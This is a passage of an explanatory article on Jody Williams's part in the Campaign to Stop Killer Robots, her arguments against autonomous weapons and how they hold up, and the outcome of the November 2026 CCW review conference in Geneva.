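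Williams sometimes makes the campaign sound like something she and Goose began at home, while Wareham's account starts with the invitation from Human Rights Watch. The two accounts describe different steps. Williams called for a ban in print and, by her own account, persuaded Goose to act. Human Rights Watch then provided the meeting, the research and the coordinator. The Nobel Women's Initiative was one of several founding organisations, so Williams is a co-founder, but she played a smaller part in this coalition than in the ICBL.

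### Laureates and experts in Geneva

Her main job was to speak in public and recruit other laureates. In November 2013, seven months after the London launch, the members of the CCW agreed to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons. At those talks, in Geneva in May 2014, Williams delivered a joint statement in which more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners asked for a ban on weapons that could select and attack targets "without meaningful human control". They warned that such weapons might start an arms race and make it easier to go to war.

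The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) lists Archbishop Desmond Tutu among the signatories, along with four former presidents: Lech Wałęsa of Poland, Oscar Arias of Costa Rica, F.W. de Klerk of South Africa and José Ramos-Horta of Timor-Leste. Nobel-winning organisations such as Amnesty International also signed. A good part of the list came from Williams's own circle, since seven signatories were members of the Nobel Women's Initiative and another was the ICBL. Few signatories had special knowledge of robotics, but Jayantha Dhanapala, who signed for the Pugwash scientists' organisation, knew arms control from his time as the UN's disarmament chief.

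The Geneva meeting also gave Williams an issue that connected her two campaigns. The organisers had invited eighteen experts, all men, to speak on ethics, law, technology and military operations. In "Even Killer Robots Have a Gender Gap", published by Foreign Policy on 11 June 2014, she wrote that officials had quietly told men in the campaign that there were "no suitable women to fill the slots". Norway was the only government to protest officially. It cited Security Council Resolution 1325, which urges states to include more women in decisions about peace and security, and noted that the campaign's own events at the meeting had a balance of men and women.

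The officials' excuse was weak. Docherty had written the first long report on the subject, taught at Harvard, and was on the list of experts the campaign had offered to journalists a year before. Williams objected to who got to advise governments. She didn't argue that autonomous weapons were a women's issue, since they would affect men and women alike. Article 36 responded by asking men in the field to pledge not to speak on all-male panels, and more than three dozen signed within days. Other campaigners compiled lists of women whom governments could invite next time.

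Wareham coordinated the campaign day to day until March 2021, when she handed the work to the campaign's own staff. By then the campaign had 172 member organisations in 62 countries, up from 54 in 25 countries in 2014. The ICBL had grown far larger in less time. Williams continued to appear when the campaign needed a famous speaker. In October 2019, she gave a news conference at the UN in New York during the General Assembly with Wareham and the technologist Liz O'Sullivan, while the campaign's robot stood outside.

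Since then she has devoted less of her public work to autonomous weapons. Her official biography lists 28 articles, interviews and news reports from October 2022 to September 2026. Most of the titles are about the UN, Ukraine, landmines, women's rights or political prisoners. Only one is plainly about autonomous weapons. Its headline translates as "You cannot surrender to a machine", and it appeared in the German publication Tagesspiegel Background in February 2024.

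## What are her arguments against autonomous weapons, and how well do they hold up?

Williams made her fullest case in a two-part essay for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, *Killer Robots: A Third Revolution in Warfare?*, whose latest examples come from 2019. Some of her arguments concern things machines do badly and could weaken as machines improve, while others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. She did not separate the two kinds, but the difference matters because governments opposed to a ban argue that better technology will make her objections obsolete.

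### Can a machine follow the laws of war?

Much of her case rests on two rules, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military targets from homes, schools and hospitals, and to aim only at combatants and military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

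Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy a truck carrying a rocket launcher. The drone finds the truck at the edge of a market. A man with a rifle stands next to it, and telling whether he is a guard or a farmer who carries a gun against thieves is a problem of distinction. The truck is a lawful target, but hitting it would probably kill ten shoppers. Ten deaths may not be excessive if the crew is about to fire on a town, but they almost certainly are if the launcher has broken down and the crew is waiting for a tow. The drone's camera might record nearly the same picture in both cases.

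Williams argued that machines would react badly to unexpected changes like these and lack the empathy and compassion that such decisions need. In a 2016 interview with Firstpost, she said that autonomous weapons "cannot possibly comply with the laws of war".

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued the opposite since the 2000s. He argues that a robot has no fear of dying, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, and that it does not take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Some people consider developing such weapons a moral duty for this reason, according to *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The think tank Third Way expects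 autonomy to make weapons safer and more precise at first but to add new risks later, according to its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*.

"Cannot possibly" is too strong, because navies have long had guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and at sea almost anything approaching at that speed is a missile. The market is a much harder case. Arkin was also comparing real soldiers with a machine that nobody had built. Williams's argument therefore supports strict limits on where armies use these weapons and what the weapons target, more than a total ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross took roughly this position in 2021, when it recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the November 2026 treaty talks, urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human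 control" over the use of force.

Williams also warned that programmers would pass their biases on to the weapons. She cited facial recognition, which already had problems with bias and which some weapons would probably use. Soldiers are biased too, however, and engineers can at least test software and correct it before anyone uses it. Still, a fault in a program affects every weapon that runs it, so it can endanger more people than one prejudiced soldier can. Tests also help only if they resemble the conditions of the war, and armies seldom know in advance where they will fight.

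### Who answers for a war crime?

Williams wrote that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it is unclear whether the manufacturer, the programmer, the commander or even the robot would be responsible, and victims would struggle to get justice. The objection was still prominent in 2026, appearing in the headline *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has replied that a person still decides to program the weapon and send it into battle, and the law can hold that person responsible. In 2019, CCW members adopted guiding principles that similarly state that accountability cannot pass to machines.

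Holding the commander responsible works well for the clearest crimes. A commander who sends a weapon to kill villagers is guilty, however the weapon finds them. In many cases, so is a commander who uses a weapon knowing that it can't tell villagers from soldiers. But this approach works badly when the commander had good reason to trust the machine and it killed civilians for a reason nobody foresaw. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so there may be nobody to convict. Courts face the same difficulty when a guided missile malfunctions, but an autonomous weapon makes more of its own choices and so has more ways to behave unexpectedly. Williams identified a real gap, though a more predictable machine would narrow it.

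### What happens when two of them meet?

In her most original example, a commander attacks with a swarm of autonomous jets carrying autonomous missiles, and the enemy responds with a swarm of its own. Neither side knows how the other's machines are programmed, so nobody can predict what they will do when they meet. Hackers might also interfere, and the fighting could get out of control and even lead to nuclear war. Williams quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, on "the speed, the chaos, the bloodiness and the friction" of a war fought in microseconds.

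Her argument applies even to well-made machines, because swarms that each work exactly as their designers intended could still be disastrous in combination. Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging before they recovered most of the loss within the hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but there is no neutral authority with the power to stop a battle.

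Shanahan was not asking for a ban, however. Speed is also why armies want these weapons, since a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Governments could keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces and require a human decision before any attack that widens a war. These rules would deal with the worst of the danger without banning every autonomous weapon, but they depend on rivals trusting each other to follow them. Third Way considers international agreements necessary but warns that rogue actors could ignore them.

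### What if the machine were perfect?

Williams would oppose autonomous weapons even if they never mistook a civilian for a soldier, because she believes that letting a machine kill people violates their right to life and their dignity. At the UN in 2019, she said that such weapons were "crossing a moral and ethical Rubicon", according to Lederer of the Associated Press.

It is hard to say what the victim loses. A soldier killed by an artillery shell gets no individual consideration either, since the gun crew may be miles away and never see him. And if machines killed ten civilians in a battle where human soldiers would have killed twenty, refusing to use them for the sake of dignity would mean accepting ten more deaths. Williams's essay does not address this case. Her argument will not convince people who judge weapons only by how many innocent people they kill, and those who think a person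 must take responsibility for every decision to kill are likely to oppose autonomous weapons already.

She also makes a more practical argument, that autonomous weapons would make war easier to start. She described drone pilots who left the job in distress, including one who learned that he had taken part in strikes that killed 1,626 people. An autonomous drone would have no pilot to feel such distress or talk about it publicly. But the American drone programme carried on despite the pilots' distress, which therefore can't have been much of a restraint. The number of soldiers a government expects to lose probably matters more. Protecting one's own soldiers is good, and armour and long-range missiles do it too. But a government that risks no soldiers has one less reason to avoid a war, and better machines would make this problem worse.

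Williams also feared that police officers and border guards would use autonomous weapons to suppress protests, above all in authoritarian states. In an essay for Vice, she pointed to North Dakota, which had let its police arm drones with tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets. Those drones were not autonomous, so they show only that weapons spread from armies to police forces. But a perfectly obedient machine would fire on a crowd even when ordered to in situations where soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse. This is one of her best arguments, and it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. Acting on it would require a broader treaty than the one governments have discussed in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers armed conflict but not ordinary policing. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances",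 and a separate treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same.

Her argument about money is the weakest. She applied it to autonomous weapons in an interview that Common Dreams (2021) reported, but it is an objection to military spending in general. The same argument would support using autonomous weapons if they turned out cheaper than the soldiers and aircraft they replaced.

### "You cannot ban what you cannot define"

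Williams reported that the United States, Israel, South Korea, Russia and China called a ban premature because nobody could define the weapon. She called this a diversion. Campaigners already had a working definition. Human Rights Watch described them in 2016 as weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". But "meaningful" is hard to define. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a computer's list formally controls the attack, but may be doing little more than pressing a button.

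In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026), an AFP story. That is good evidence that the problem could be solved. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the expert group's report from that month as heavily watered down. Governments can also agree on how to describe a weapon without agreeing to give it up.

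Opponents also argue that existing law is enough. The United States largely favours letting each country impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The rules of distinction and proportionality do already apply to every weapon, but they also applied to landmines and did not keep them out of fields and footpaths. A specific ban is easier to apply because nobody has to work out what a commander expected from an attack. But it also forbids uses that would otherwise be lawful, so its supporters have to show that those uses are worth giving up.

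### How far does the landmine comparison go?

Landmines and autonomous weapons both kill without anyone choosing the victim at that moment, and Third Way counts mines as an old kind of autonomous weapon. The two campaigns also involve many of the same people and have met the same obstacle, the consensus rule.

Much of the case against landmines rests on the fact that a mine explodes under a soldier or a child alike and cannot improve. Autonomous weapons can improve, so an argument based on their present failures may not last. The campaign against autonomous weapons also still has few confirmed victims to point to, and investigators who examine a drone's wreckage often cannot tell whether a pilot approved its last attack.

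Autonomous weapons also differ from landmines in military value. Many armies could give up antipersonnel mines without losing much, or thought they could until Russia invaded Ukraine. The largest powers expect far more from artificial intelligence. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* cites a senior executive at one of China's biggest defence companies who said that AI would be the "brain" of future warfare. A government that believes this will want strong evidence that its rivals are complying with a ban.

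Such evidence would be hard to get. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, but autonomy is mostly software, and much of it, such as the programs that steer a drone or recognise a vehicle, has civilian uses. The illegal part might be a single setting that lets the drone fire without human approval, and an army could change it with an update after the inspectors left. This is a serious problem for a ban, although the Mine Ban Treaty also relies heavily on governments' reports about themselves and on the findings of outsiders such as Landmine Monitor.

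In *Killer robots are not "inevitable"*, Williams (2015) relied on the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, and complained that people call a weapon inevitable to discourage others from opposing it. But the laser ban only helps her case while autonomous weapons have not yet been used in battle.

### Were her predictions right?

In March 2019 Williams and fellow activists said that autonomous weapons could be deployed in three to four years, in 2022 or 2023. Deployment may have come sooner. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones in 2020 that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets in those attacks, or whether they had killed anyone.

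By November 2026 Amnesty International was calling autonomous weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat" (Common Dreams, *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*, 2026). Accounts of how widely armies use them vary. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, described growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, "particularly drones". But many military drones have pilots, and software that suggests targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon either. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, is more precise, citing activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few instances but are not yet widespread. These activists have a strong incentive to stress the danger, so their caution is credible.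 Williams was about right on when the weapons would arrive, but they have not yet transformed warfare as she feared.

She also predicted in the Georgetown essay that consensus would "never" lead the CCW to deal with autonomous weapons in any meaningful way, and that governments would negotiate a treaty outside the UN unless the CCW changed course dramatically. She counted thirty countries in favour of a ban at the time.

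### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026, was the best test of that prediction so far. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In a video message to delegates, he asked for a legally binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

Support for binding rules had grown a great deal since Williams's essay. On 22 October fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Ireland and six other countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push at the conference. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding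 instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, tracked the text as it weakened. Most states had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, under the draft, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, but the draft now left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to those words too. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

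The final mandate gives states until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but does not settle whether that instrument will be legally binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, told reporters the mandate showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". A diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules called it disappointing but said it "could have been much worse". Any member can still veto the result, and Russia and the United States have given no sign that they will accept binding rules by 2028.

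The General Assembly has no such veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That number overstates support for a treaty, because such resolutions are not binding and a government gives up little by voting for one. The number of states that asked for binding rules in Geneva, about a hundred, is a better measure.

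Williams has been right so far about the consensus rule. The CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in thirty years, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), although its members agreed in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Her forecast of a treaty from outside the UN has not come true. She wrote that supporters of a ban already believed the CCW had run its course, yet they were still negotiating there in 2026. Løvold now expects states that want binding rules to pursue them elsewhere. Reuters reported that observers and former military officials had called for something similar, but it named no government that had offered to host talks, as Canada did for landmines in 1996.
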